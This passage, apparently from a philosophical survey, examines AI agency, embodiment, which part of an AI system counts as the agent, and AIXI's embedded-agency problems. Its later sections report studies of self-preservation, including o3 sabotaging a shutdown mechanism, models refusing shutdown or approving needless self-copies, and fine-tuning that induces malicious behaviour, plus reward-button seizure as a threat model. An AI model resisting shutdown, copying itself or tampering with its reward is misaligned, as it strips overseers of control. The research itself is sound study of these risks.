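In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use the first two premises against language models, but they undermine the third by allowing that habits can sustain themselves, as a metabolism does. For example, a philosopher who struggles to write a good paper is preserving an identity as a philosopher. If habits count, it is no longer obvious that a precarious, self-sustaining system needs a biological body.

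The second premise is also open to question. Suppose a company will delete a program unless it earns enough to pay for its server. The program's continued existence then depends on what it does. An enactivist can answer that the company imposed this condition and that the program does not produce its own code. The first point does not distinguish the program from a bacterium, which did not choose to need sugar either. The second does, because a bacterium makes its own parts, but the sceptic about the protocell would still ask why that turns a need into a goal.

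Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, respond to the related claim that only the struggle to survive produces intelligence. They argue that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal, and that developers could give a digital system a goal that is difficult enough. This works against that claim, but it doesn't answer the enactivists, who care about whose goal it is, not how hard it is to achieve.

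In *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis in logic, Miller (2025) argues for a weaker requirement and distinguishes being a body, having a body and being embodied. Any connected lump of matter is a body. To have a body, a thinking thing must also be able to sense the outside world. A person born without any senses would not have a body by this definition, because nothing beyond the brain would affect their experience. To be embodied, a thinking thing must also directly control some physical objects. Somebody who can see and hear but cannot move even their eyes has a body but is not embodied. The objects need not be attached to the thinker, so a person who could move a lamp by thought alone would control it as directly as they control their hand.

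Miller then considers a brain in a vat that receives signals from a simulated world. It isn't embodied, since it controls nothing physical, but it could still be an agent:

1. To act intentionally, a system must expect certain sensations to follow from what it does.
2. It can develop such expectations only by comparing them with feedback from outside its own mind.
3. A system that gets such feedback from things it controls has a sense of being embodied, even if its world is a simulation.
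4. Therefore, an agent needs a sense of being embodied, but not an actual body.

The first two premises draw on how brains control movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to its sensory systems, which use it to predict the result. This is why people aren't startled when they turn their heads and their hair brushes their necks. If the prediction is wrong, the brain can adjust.

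Miller supports the second premise by claiming that a dreamer cannot be wrong about what their dreamed actions will lead to, because the same mind produces both. But people in dreams try to run and find that they can't, so a mind can apparently surprise itself. The third premise is weaker still. Miller sometimes describes the sense of embodiment as a belief, but a bacterium gets feedback from swimming without believing anything. Sumpy, the file-tending program, can check, without any notion of a body, whether its commands worked. The argument supports only a requirement for outside feedback, which is close to Franklin and Graesser's condition that an agent's actions affect what it senses later.

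### How much a body can do by itself

Robotics provides better evidence that bodies matter, though for a different claim. Toymakers have long built figures that walk down a slope without a motor. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes a larger version weighing 4.8 kg. The machine has no computer, and its legs swing forward under their own weight. It walks at 0.51 metres per second down a slope of 3.1 degrees, and gravity supplies the 1.3 watts it needs.

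Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport, which is the energy a walker uses divided by the product of its weight and the distance it travels. For a machine that gets all its energy from walking downhill, this equals the sine of the slope angle, which is about 0.054 here.

*Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that add motors or air-driven muscles to passive-dynamic designs so that they can walk on level ground.

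| Robot | Weight | Source of power | Control | Total cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 12.7 kg | A spring that pushes off at each ankle | 68 lines of code, about 20 bits of sensor information per step | 0.2 |
| Delft | 8 kg | Compressed-gas muscles at the hip | About 30 lines of code, which use only the moment of foot contact | 5.3 |
| MIT | 2.75 kg | Motors at the ankles | A learning program that runs 200 times a second | 10.5 |

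Scientific American reported that the Cornell robot uses about as much energy for its weight as a person walking, while Honda's Asimo, whose computer constantly controls every joint, uses about ten times as much. The comparison is unfair to Asimo, which can also stand still and shake hands, while the Cornell robot can only walk forward. At its best, the Cornell robot walked successfully in about 30% of attempts, and only one of the foot designs its builders tried worked at all.

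The high totals for the other two robots come from parts other than their legs. The Delft robot's muscles have a mechanical cost of only 0.08, but the robot wastes most of its stored energy lowering the gas pressure. The MIT robot's total is high because it carries a powerful computer but is light and slow.

Researchers call the body's contribution morphological computation. For example, a wheeled robot from 1998 had two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears. Ziemke reports that this spacing reduced the processing the robot needed to respond to particular sound frequencies.

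*Quantifying Morphological Computation* (2013) proposes ways to measure the contribution. One of them asks how much the current state of the world, *W*, reveals about the next state, *W′*, to somebody who already knows the controller's action, *A*. "World" here includes the robot's body. The measure is the conditional mutual information

*I*(*W′*; *W* | *A*) = Σ *p*(*w′*, *w*, *a*) log₂ [*p*(*w′* | *w*, *a*) / *p*(*w′* | *a*)],

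where the sum runs over all combinations of next state, current state and action. It is zero if the action alone settles the probabilities of what happens next.

Suppose the only thing that varies is which leg is in front, left or right with equal probability. The controller sends one of two signals at random.

- If the legs swap at every step whatever the signal, the current state settles the next one. The measure is 1 bit, and the body does all the work.
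- If one signal always brings the left leg forward and the other the right leg, the current state adds nothing. The measure is 0 bits.
- If one signal means "swap" and the other means "stay", the next state depends on both the legs and the signal. The measure is again 1 bit, although the controller matters as much as the body.

The third case shows that the measure can overstate the body's contribution. *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop* (2015) therefore suggests counting only the information that the current state provides on its own. This leaves the first two scores unchanged and lowers the third to 0.

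Neither version measures agency. A swinging pendulum can score highly without a controller. The unpowered walker's leg swings forward without anything moving it on purpose. The MIT machine is by far the least energy-efficient of the powered robots, but it is the only one that learns from the results of its own actions, so it is the only one with a good claim to meet Butlin's condition for agency.

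The walkers do show that examining a controller alone can be misleading. Somebody who read the Cornell robot's 68 lines of code without seeing its legs would have little reason to expect it to walk. Similarly, a safety test of an AI model without its tools may underestimate what the whole system can do.

### Intelligence without a body

Ma and Narayanan think that intelligence needs grounding, which ties symbols to something outside them. For example, a program's symbol for "disk full" is grounded if it reliably occurs when the disk accepts no more data. Embodiment, by which they mean presence in physical space, provides grounding, but they think a system can also get it in other ways.

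One paper defines intelligence as four abilities: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Language models can predict without grounding. The other three abilities need grounding because the system has to tell better states from worse ones and find out what its actions change. But a digital environment with consistent rules can provide that grounding. For instance, reinforcement learning systems have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without using a physical board.

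Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that runs on a server and has the task of earning a certain sum by a deadline. It keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and looks for work online. It might sell code fixes or small programs, compare what each earns and do more of what pays best. A human helper transfers money and completes tests designed to keep out bots, but follows only direct instructions.

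Ma and Narayanan require all the ideas to come from the agent, so the intelligence is the agent's own, even if one objects that it is borrowing the helper's body. The example still shows that some digital tasks need a body, even if it belongs to someone else. This matters for safety because an AI system that can pay or persuade people does not need a robot to affect the physical world.

Another objection is that the agent is embodied because the computer it runs on is a physical object. Ma and Narayanan answer that a computation does not depend on the physical form of the machine. This is true of the calculation, but a power cut would still end the agent's attempt to earn money. The objection confuses embodiment with embeddedness, since depending on hardware makes the agent embedded in the physical world but does not give it a body.

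Ma and Narayanan define an agent as something that senses and acts in a continuing loop, and they stipulate that it need not be embodied. Their argument does not settle whether agency needs a body, because they argue for their conclusion about intelligence but assume the one about agency. Intelligence and agency can exist separately, since a bacterium qualifies as a minimal agent without being able to pass an exam, and a language model could pass many exams without pursuing any goal.

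### Two accounts of language models

Barandiaran and Almendros assess language models by the three conditions for minimal agency and conclude that they are not autonomous agents. A language model lacks individuality because it depends on people and machines, rather than its own activity, to build and maintain it. It lacks normativity because its developers choose the error measure or reward that shapes it. It partly fails interactional asymmetry because it does nothing until a prompt arrives.

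The last verdict is only partial because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to something rolling downhill that can reshape the slope ahead of it. They also distinguish purposeful action from text that merely has the structure of purpose. The model, which they call a "library-that-talks", can write a sensible plan because it learned from many plans that people wrote for their own purposes.

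One piece of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. They write that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it to look, but developers now train models to check and revise their own reasoning, a technique the paper itself describes. But noticing an error does not show that the standard the model applies is its own, so an enactivist can accept the improvement and still deny that the model is an agent.

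Barandiaran and Almendros deny that a language model, even with suitable additions, is an agent in the sense that a person or a bacterium is. They accept that such a system might already deserve the name "autonomous agent" if the term means only a system that automatically completes a series of tasks.

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks how we could conceive of consciousness in disembodied AI systems, not whether they are agents, but his definition of "disembodied" is useful because it is more exact than most. He grants that chat models run on physical computers, but he calls them disembodied because they do not interact in continuous time with a lasting, spatial world through a body that confines their perception and action to one place. Humans and other animals do interact this way, and they share that world with others like them.

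The difference is clearest in timing. Somebody could pause a chat model after any word and restart it a year later without changing the rest of its answer. If a mouse paused while running from a cat, the cat would keep chasing it.

Shanahan deliberately limits his account to chat models of early 2024 without tools, images, trained reasoning or memory between conversations. The account therefore does not settle how disembodied their successors are.

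### What tools, memory and robots change

A tool-using agent is still easy to pause, but its surroundings now keep changing while it is paused. If it is suspended while bidding in an online auction, it may lose. Its files also last from one session to the next, and people and other programs can change them. It therefore meets some of Shanahan's conditions for embodiment, though it has no body in one place.

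Memory matters for agency because it lets a system carry a goal forward. Barandiaran and Almendros compared a plain language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and pursues his aims using notes and photographs. They accepted that memory, planning and tools make the model more clearly the source of its actions, but doubted that such systems would be reliable. In their example, an agent that is 98% accurate at making a cake may still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step of a task has a 98% chance of going right and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of a perfect result falls to about half after 34 steps. Levine reports software tasks long enough to suggest that agents now avoid or correct many such mistakes.

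Controlling a robot gives a model a body that can sense and move. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Some models turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. Others write short programs that call ready-made routines for seeing and moving. In the second case, the robot is much like any other tool, so it adds to what the model can do without obviously changing what kind of system the model is.

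The survey ranks robots from level 0, where a person controls every movement, to level 5, where a robot can work anywhere. It places current general-purpose models at level 3, meaning they can follow instructions through several steps in moderately varied conditions but need somebody available to help when they get stuck. At level 4, a robot would complete long tasks and recover from routine failures with nobody on site. The survey found no evidence of robots working at this level for sustained periods across a broad domain. For now, language models act more independently through software than through robots, although only the robots have bodies in the ordinary sense.

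None of these additions would satisfy an enactivist. A robot that recharges its battery still doesn't build or repair itself, and a model's notes don't keep the model in existence. Developers would have to make a system that sustained itself by its own activity and took its goals from doing so. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether a digital system could do this. They warn that agents with their own norms would be the most powerful assistants and the most dangerous, because they could revolt. They suggest that the lack of such agency in current models may be a safety feature. A designer could weaken the can-collecting robot's motive for protecting its battery by changing its reward, but in a precarious system, staying in existence would be the source of the other goals.

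## Which part of an AI system is the agent

A dog's body marks out one agent because the dog's appetite, legs and memory of where the food is stay together and end when the dog dies. In an AI system, the corresponding parts can exist separately. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a sceptical paper on AI consciousness, asks what "it" refers to when a company runs many copies of a model, restores old versions and rebuilds conversations on different hardware.

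A travel company might build a booking assistant on one of Anthropic's Claude models. The company writes instructions that give the assistant a name and a manner, connects it to airline websites and a payment tool, and lets it keep notes on each customer. Thousands of customers use it at once. One of them, Rosa, wants a flight to Lisbon for under £400, and the assistant checks fares every day until it finds one. It is not obvious which part of this system is pursuing the cheap flight.

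### The candidates

Abel and colleagues made the choice of boundary part of a reference frame, and for AI systems that boundary can be drawn in unusually many ways. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) lists six coherent boundaries for an AI self that Douglas and colleagues distinguish. The table applies them to the booking assistant.

| Candidate | In the booking assistant | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
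| Weights | The trained numbers behind every conversation | Deleting every copy of them |
| Running instance | The process handling Rosa's conversation | Ending that conversation |
| Character | The manner and values that customers meet | Training or prompting that replaces them |
| Collective | All the copies now running | Switching them all off |
| Lineage | The series of Claude models, past and future | Retiring the whole series |
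| Whole deployment | The model with its instructions, tools and notes | Closing the service |

"Running instance" could mean the hardware or the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* why the hardware is a poor candidate. One chip may process many customers' conversations at the same time, and successive messages from one customer may go to data centres in different states. They therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, compares such an instance to an online shopping cart, which the shopper can use as one lasting object even though many servers may store it.

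In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers ties the system we talk to even more closely to the conversation. If a cheap model greets Rosa and a more capable one takes over for the payment, Chalmers counts one continuing thread because the second model continues the same conversation, whereas Beckmann and Butlin count two virtual instances.

### Does anything last through a conversation?

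The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting partner in a conversation with an AI is an illusion. Ten replies might come from ten data centres, and he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the replies.

Beckmann and Butlin answer that much more information passes from one step to the next. As a language model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that represent what it has worked out so far, and it reuses them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the step at token 101 has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier steps (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers. Some of this information works like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began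 the line, and it steered the words towards that ending.

If the conversation moves to another server with the same model, the server usually recomputes these numbers from the transcript, with almost identical results. A different model has to compute its own numbers and might arrive at "habit" instead. This is why Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model brings a new mind. Birch could reply that they have conceded his point, since the transcript and the weights are enough to rebuild everything else. The dispute is then over whether a connection through a transcript is enough for one mind to persist, which the engineering facts don't settle.

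In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) locate the character in the exchange between user and model, so it can survive a change of model. They apply Dennett's argument about real patterns, since a user such as Rosa can predict that the assistant will remember her budget without knowing which model is running. They offer this only as a plausible view for people who already accept Dennett's account of mental states.

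### The case for personas

The character can also change within a single conversation. Over many messages, some users have coaxed chat models into talking as a conscious being that Chalmers calls "Aura". If that happened to Rosa's assistant, the weights and the conversation would stay the same, but the assistant might say it wants freedom from monitoring.

Beckmann and Butlin argue that such a shift may mark a different individual. Their evidence comes from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity. A layer's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a persona vector, researchers record this activity while the model displays a trait, such as flattery, and again while it suppresses the trait, then take the difference. Adding the vector to the activity strengthens the trait, and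 subtracting it weakens the trait.

Some of these directions affect behaviour far outside the setting in which researchers found them. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, while models trained on secure code did not. Insecure code is unlikely to have taught the model political opinions, so the training probably pushed it along an "evil" direction it already had. Later experiments supported this explanation by using such directions alone to produce and suppress the behaviour.

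Lu and colleagues mapped the space more widely by having three open-weight models play 275 roles. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation in activity across roles in Gemma 2, eight in Qwen 3 and nineteen in Llama 3.3. The main direction runs from roles like librarian and teacher to ghost and demon. As a conversation drew Qwen towards Aura, its activity drifted away from the librarian end. When the researchers stopped the drift, the Aura behaviour disappeared.

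Beckmann and Butlin then edited the stored numbers from Qwen's earlier replies in an Aura conversation without changing the text. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, while the edited model called itself a language model all ten times. The character therefore lasts partly because the model reuses the numbers stored from its earlier replies.

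They develop two views from this. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, so Rosa's conversation would contain two minds, one after the other. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, so the same helpful assistant is present in every customer's conversation at once.

Both views have problems. One treats a change of persona as a change of mind, even when memories carry over. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became a very different man after an iron rod passed through his brain, but he kept his memories, and most people think he was still Gage. Aura likewise has access to everything the assistant worked out before the shift. The model-persona view instead posits a single mind that shares no memories between conversations, so it might believe in one conversation that Lisbon's airport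 is on strike and in another that it is open. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that both views remain serious candidates, as does the view that the agent is the plain virtual instance.

The model-persona view depends most on personas occupying separate regions with real boundaries, but the evidence is weakest there. So far there is only partial evidence for about three personas: the assistant, the evil persona and Aura. The map of roles comes from one study of three models, and the editing experiment used one model. In another test, the model's position on the main direction while it read the user's messages hardly depended on which persona was writing the replies, so a persona may not be active all the time. Loi adds that finding a way to control a trait is different from finding the boundary of an individual. For example, coffee changes how alert people are without turning them into somebody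 else.

### From minds to agents

Beckmann and Butlin ask about minds, partly to learn whose welfare might matter, but much of their evidence also applies to agents. With the same weights and tools, the assistant persona would probably refuse to pay for Rosa's ticket with a stolen card, while the evil persona might do it. A safety test of one persona is therefore weak evidence about another. The argument over whether Gage was the same person matters less here, since his employer needed to know how he would behave either way.

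Their candidates also lack what an agent needs to pursue a goal for weeks. Rosa's request is saved in a file of notes, so if her conversation closes tonight and a new one opens the file tomorrow, the search continues. By then the virtual instance has ended, and the persona contains no information about Lisbon. Only the whole deployment has both the goal and the means to keep pursuing it. It may therefore be the right unit for predicting what the assistant will still be doing next month, even if the persona is the right one for predicting whether it will cheat.

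### Counting agents for the law

Courts can't leave open which part of an AI system is the agent if somebody has to pay damages. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) divide the legal problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity connects each action of an AI system to a responsible human. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can deter the systems themselves. They think both are necessary because people use agents to avoid supervising every decision.

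One example used to explain thick identity involves twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both twins are satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing either one alone still fails, because the other remains free to pursue their shared aims. The law therefore has to treat them as a single agent. For this purpose, the number of agents depends on how their goals are connected, not on the number of bodies.

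This is hard to apply to software. The booking assistant might start many copies of itself to compare fares, shut most of them down within minutes, and consult another company's model. The company that runs it might replace every part of it over a year. Two copies might also behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet reliably determine a model's goals from its weights.

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid most of these puzzles by creating a legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. It can hold money, sign contracts and be sued. The AI manager has a secret digital key and can issue limited permissions, such as letting one copy look up fares and another spend up to £400. An airline checks the permission without asking which copy it is dealing with, and the purchase legally counts as the A-corp's act.

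This would solve the thin problem for any AI system that acts through an A-corp, since each A-corp has a registered owner. Its solution to the thick problem is more speculative. Instrumental convergence gives the systems running an A-corp a reason to guard its resources, and so to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that share control with the wrong systems will waste their resources and fail, and the survivors should behave like coherent agents that respond to fines. But an AI manager may find it as hard as a court does to identify another system's goals. An A-corp that profits from undetected fraud could also be coherent and survive for a long time.

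### Recognising a character without counting

Loi notes that people sometimes read an unfamiliar text and say "this is so Claude", even without knowing which model, process or conversation produced it. Listeners recognise David Gilmour's guitar style in the same way, even when somebody else is playing.

Loi claims that if raters still agreed about new texts on new subjects after researchers had removed the brand name and familiar catchphrases, the best explanation might be a real pattern of dispositions, such as what the system notices in a question and how it handles disagreement. Nobody has yet shown that raters would agree under those conditions, and their judgements may turn out to follow a stereotype.

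Even if the character were real, it would not identify an individual. Rosa could find the same character in a new conversation with no memory of her, or see the character change within one conversation. Recognizing a character is therefore of limited legal use, since a court can't fine a style that other models and human parodists can copy. Predicting behavior doesn't require identifying an individual. If a character reliably asks before spending money, the travel company can expect a new copy to ask too, whether or not it is the same agent as yesterday's.

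### How the choice changes what is true

According to the instrumental convergence argument, a capable agent will tend to protect itself and its goals. Suppose the travel company tells the assistant that a newer Claude model will replace the current one overnight. The running process writes careful notes on Rosa's search, does not try to copy its weights, and shuts down. In the morning, the new model reads the notes and continues the search.

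If the agent is the whole deployment, it preserved itself that night, which is consistent with a theorem that agents resist replacement. If the agent is the running instance, it accepted its own end and passed on its goal, which contradicts the theorem. The weights, a third candidate, survived only if the company kept a copy, and they never had a stable goal of finding Rosa a flight, because they were also serving thousands of other customers.

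Arbel and colleagues point out that real safety policies depend on the same choice. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly to reduce any tendency to avoid shutdown. The promise can have that effect only if whatever has the goals would count the storage of its weights as its own survival. It also matters whether a goal is indexical, meaning that the agent itself must achieve it. A copy that wants Rosa to have her ticket can leave the job to another copy, but a copy that wants to help her itself cannot.

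Some evidence suggests that wording about the self affects models' behaviour. In initial tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to let "the machine", rather than "yourself", be shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that no other copy of them existed. This could mean that they treat copies as themselves, or only that the warning triggered associations with stories about machines that fight for survival.

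Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested the effect of self-descriptions more directly. They trained five open-weight models on short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to and when "I" ends, after removing any preferences or values from the dialogues. They made a separate version of each model for each of five identities, then asked every version to choose between options in imagined situations. The table gives averages over the five models.

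| "I" refers to | Increase in refusals to let that thing end | Accepts shutdown if an identical copy takes over | Accepts shutdown if an unrelated system takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 points | 74% | 18% |
| Running instance | 52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | 27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 24 points | 84% | 13% |
| Nothing specified (untrained) | – | 47% | 58% |

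Models that identified with their weights usually refused to have them deleted but accepted shutdown if the same weights were running elsewhere. Models that identified with the running instance rejected both. An observer who saw only one of these tests could easily misjudge how much a model would resist.

Accepting shutdown is not always reassuring. The four kinds of model whose "self" can exist in several places approved of making a needless extra copy of themselves 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 15% for untrained models. All these results come from multiple-choice questions, and no model could act on its answers. The results also don't show which boundary is correct, because the same models accepted whichever one their training supplied.

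### Questions to ask before ascribing a goal

Before anyone can measure how strongly an AI system pursues a goal, they have to decide which system they mean. These questions help:

1. **Which behaviour is the goal supposed to explain?** A single reply may need only the running instance, while a month of fare checks needs something that lasts a month.
2. **Where is the goal stored?** It could be in the weights, the company's instructions, the conversation or the notes.
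3. **Which replacements does it survive?** Researchers can swap one part at a time, for example by giving the old notes to a new model and then new notes to the old model.
4. **Does it survive a change of character?** A goal that disappears when a user coaxes the model into another persona belongs to something narrower than the weights.
5. **Do other copies have the same goal, and does it matter to them which copy achieves it?** If it doesn't matter, shutting down one copy may change very little.
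6. **Can the thing that has the goal also act on it?** A model without tools may describe a plan that only the whole deployment can carry out.
7. **What would count as its end?** Until somebody answers this, "it will resist shutdown" is not a definite prediction.

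## Placing the agent inside the world it acts on

Even after somebody has decided which part of a system is the agent, the standard loop places that part outside the world, as it did with the vacuum cleaner. AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, is also outside the world it acts on, and much of the research on embedded agents starts from the problems this causes.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It starts out not knowing which environment it is in, considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and chooses actions to maximise its total reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step *k* as

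*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*)),

where the last sum runs over every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ. The symbols mean the following:

- *k* is the present step and *m* is the last one. At each step the agent takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*.
- *q* is a program that represents one possible environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits.
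- *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) is the list of observations and rewards it prints when it runs *q* on a list of actions.
- 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) is the weight of a program. Each extra bit halves it, so simpler environments count for more. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out of the sum.
- The other sums average over what the agent might see next, and each "max" assumes that it will take the best action at that later step. "Arg max" picks the present action with the highest resulting value.

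Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI assigns it a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. Pressing the left button earns 1 point under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, so its expected value is 0.8. Pressing the right button earns nothing under the shorter program and 3 points under the longer one, so its expected value is 0.6, and AIXI presses left. With more steps to come, it would also take into account the value of finding out which program was right.

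The programs take the agent's actions as inputs from outside, and nothing they output can change the formula that chooses those actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) therefore calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. It compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the buttons and learns about it only from the screen. AIXI also cannot exist inside any of the worlds it considers, because a program can produce each of those worlds but no program can compute AIXI's choices.

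### The anvil problem

AI safety researchers often illustrate this problem with an anvil. Suppose an anvil hangs on a rope above a computer running a close approximation of AIXI. The program has ten steps left and earns 1 point for each step it waits, so waiting throughout earns 10 points. Pulling the rope earns 3 points immediately, but the anvil then smashes the computer, so the true total is 3.

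In the agent's experience, one step has always followed another. If it expects this to continue after it pulls the rope, it predicts 3 points followed by nine more steps at 1 point each, for a total of 12. It will wait only if it gives more than 2/9 of the weight to programs in which the rewards stop when the anvil lands.

AIXI's hypotheses include such programs, and some evidence could favour them. For example, if loosening a cable dims the picture from its camera, AIXI can learn that its observations depend on a certain box. But it can't learn by trial what happens when the box is destroyed, because it would not be there to observe the result. None of its hypotheses can describe the box as what chooses its actions, since none of them can contain AIXI. At best, it can represent its own destruction as a long run of zero rewards during which it continues to act.

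The anvil problem also limits the instrumental convergence argument. A capable agent has a reason to protect its hardware only if it understands that its future rewards depend on that hardware. A dualist agent might let somebody unplug it because it doesn't see the connection, but that ignorance would be a poor basis for safety if a more capable version could work out the connection.

### Four problems for embedded agents

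Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* at MIRI, divide the difficulties into four overlapping problems.

Decision theory, the study of how to choose among actions, becomes difficult for an embedded agent because its choice is a fact about the world that it may be able to work out in advance. Suppose an agent cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10. Calculating what it would gain by taking the $10 then requires dividing zero by zero.

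An agent that reasons by proof can even conclude that it should take $5 instead of $10. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and takes the $10 otherwise. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose that *P* has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
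2. The first half of *P* is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent's own logic can establish this.
4. Löb's theorem states that a logical system that can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*.
5. Therefore *P* has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

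People take the $10 without difficulty, but nobody can yet state exactly how they do it. Demski and Garrabrant raise the example to show this, not because they expect advanced AI to make the same mistake.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own actions does not reliably help. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect turning right to go badly because it associates that action with being damaged. Forcing it to occasionally try each action at random gives it real data, but the data can be misleading. For example, an agent applying for a job with an interviewer who can read its source code might get away with one random theft, but it would not be hired if it had a policy of stealing.

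An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so its model has to leave things out. Ordinary Bayesian learning can go wrong when every available hypothesis is false. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, equally likely at first: that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, the agent favours that hypothesis by about 58 to 1, and when tails are ten ahead, it favours the other one just as strongly. Heads and tails keep overtaking each other, so the agent never settles on either hypothesis. A model can also change what it describes. If a road crew reads your map of their unfinished road and deliberately builds the road differently, no map you draw can be accurate.

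Demski and Garrabrant call the third problem robust delegation. An agent that improves itself or builds a successor has to trust something more capable than itself, whose actions it cannot predict in detail. If programmers reward an agent by pressing a button when they approve of what it does, a capable agent could get the most reward by seizing the button. An agent that judges every plan by its current scoring rule has no reason to tamper with that rule, because plans to tamper score badly. But people still have to write the rule, and if it tells the agent to satisfy people's preferences, the agent might drug them to make their preferences easier to satisfy.

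Subsystem alignment, the fourth problem, concerns conflict inside the agent. An agent that builds houses should not create a part whose only goal is to build stairs, because that part may use up the material for the roof. Such parts can also arise by accident. If developers search through programs for one that makes good pizza, they may find one whose goals are to knead dough and chop ingredients. It scores well in tests, but it may behave differently in a kitchen where kneading no longer leads to pizza.

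### An agent that predicts its own actions

The most direct way to repair AIXI is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI, and note that earlier researchers usually assumed without proof that it would fail. Each of its hypotheses generates the whole history of alternating actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward). The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward according to those predictions. Its own action then counts as evidence, because hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight.

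The negative result concerns a very simple environment where each percept is a copy of the agent's last action. AIXI learns this easily. Suppose the copying program starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000. It predicts every percept perfectly, so the probability that AIXI gives to the whole series of percepts never falls below 1 in 1,000, however long the series gets. This limits the total error in AIXI's predictions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI has no such limit. For some endless sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero.

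The theorem does not show that joint AIXI would behave badly in practice. The bad sequences are uncomputable, and the proof lets an adversary choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce such a sequence.

The positive result depends on rescaling Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. Before rescaling, they can add up to less than 1, and the missing part represents the probability that the history ends. For example, if the agent gives 0.6 to the right symbol and 0.1 to the wrong one, dividing both by their sum of 0.7 raises them to about 0.86 and 0.14. With this adjustment, the agent eventually learns to predict any computable deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably does not extend to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

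The adjustment complicates the anvil problem because it removes the probability that the history ends, which is where joint AIXI would most naturally represent its own destruction.

Unlike AIXI, Joint AIXI treats its actions as part of the world it predicts. But it still needs unlimited computation, and it is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. It can look for patterns in its own behaviour, but none of its hypotheses correctly describes what produces that behaviour.

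### Worlds that contain similar agents

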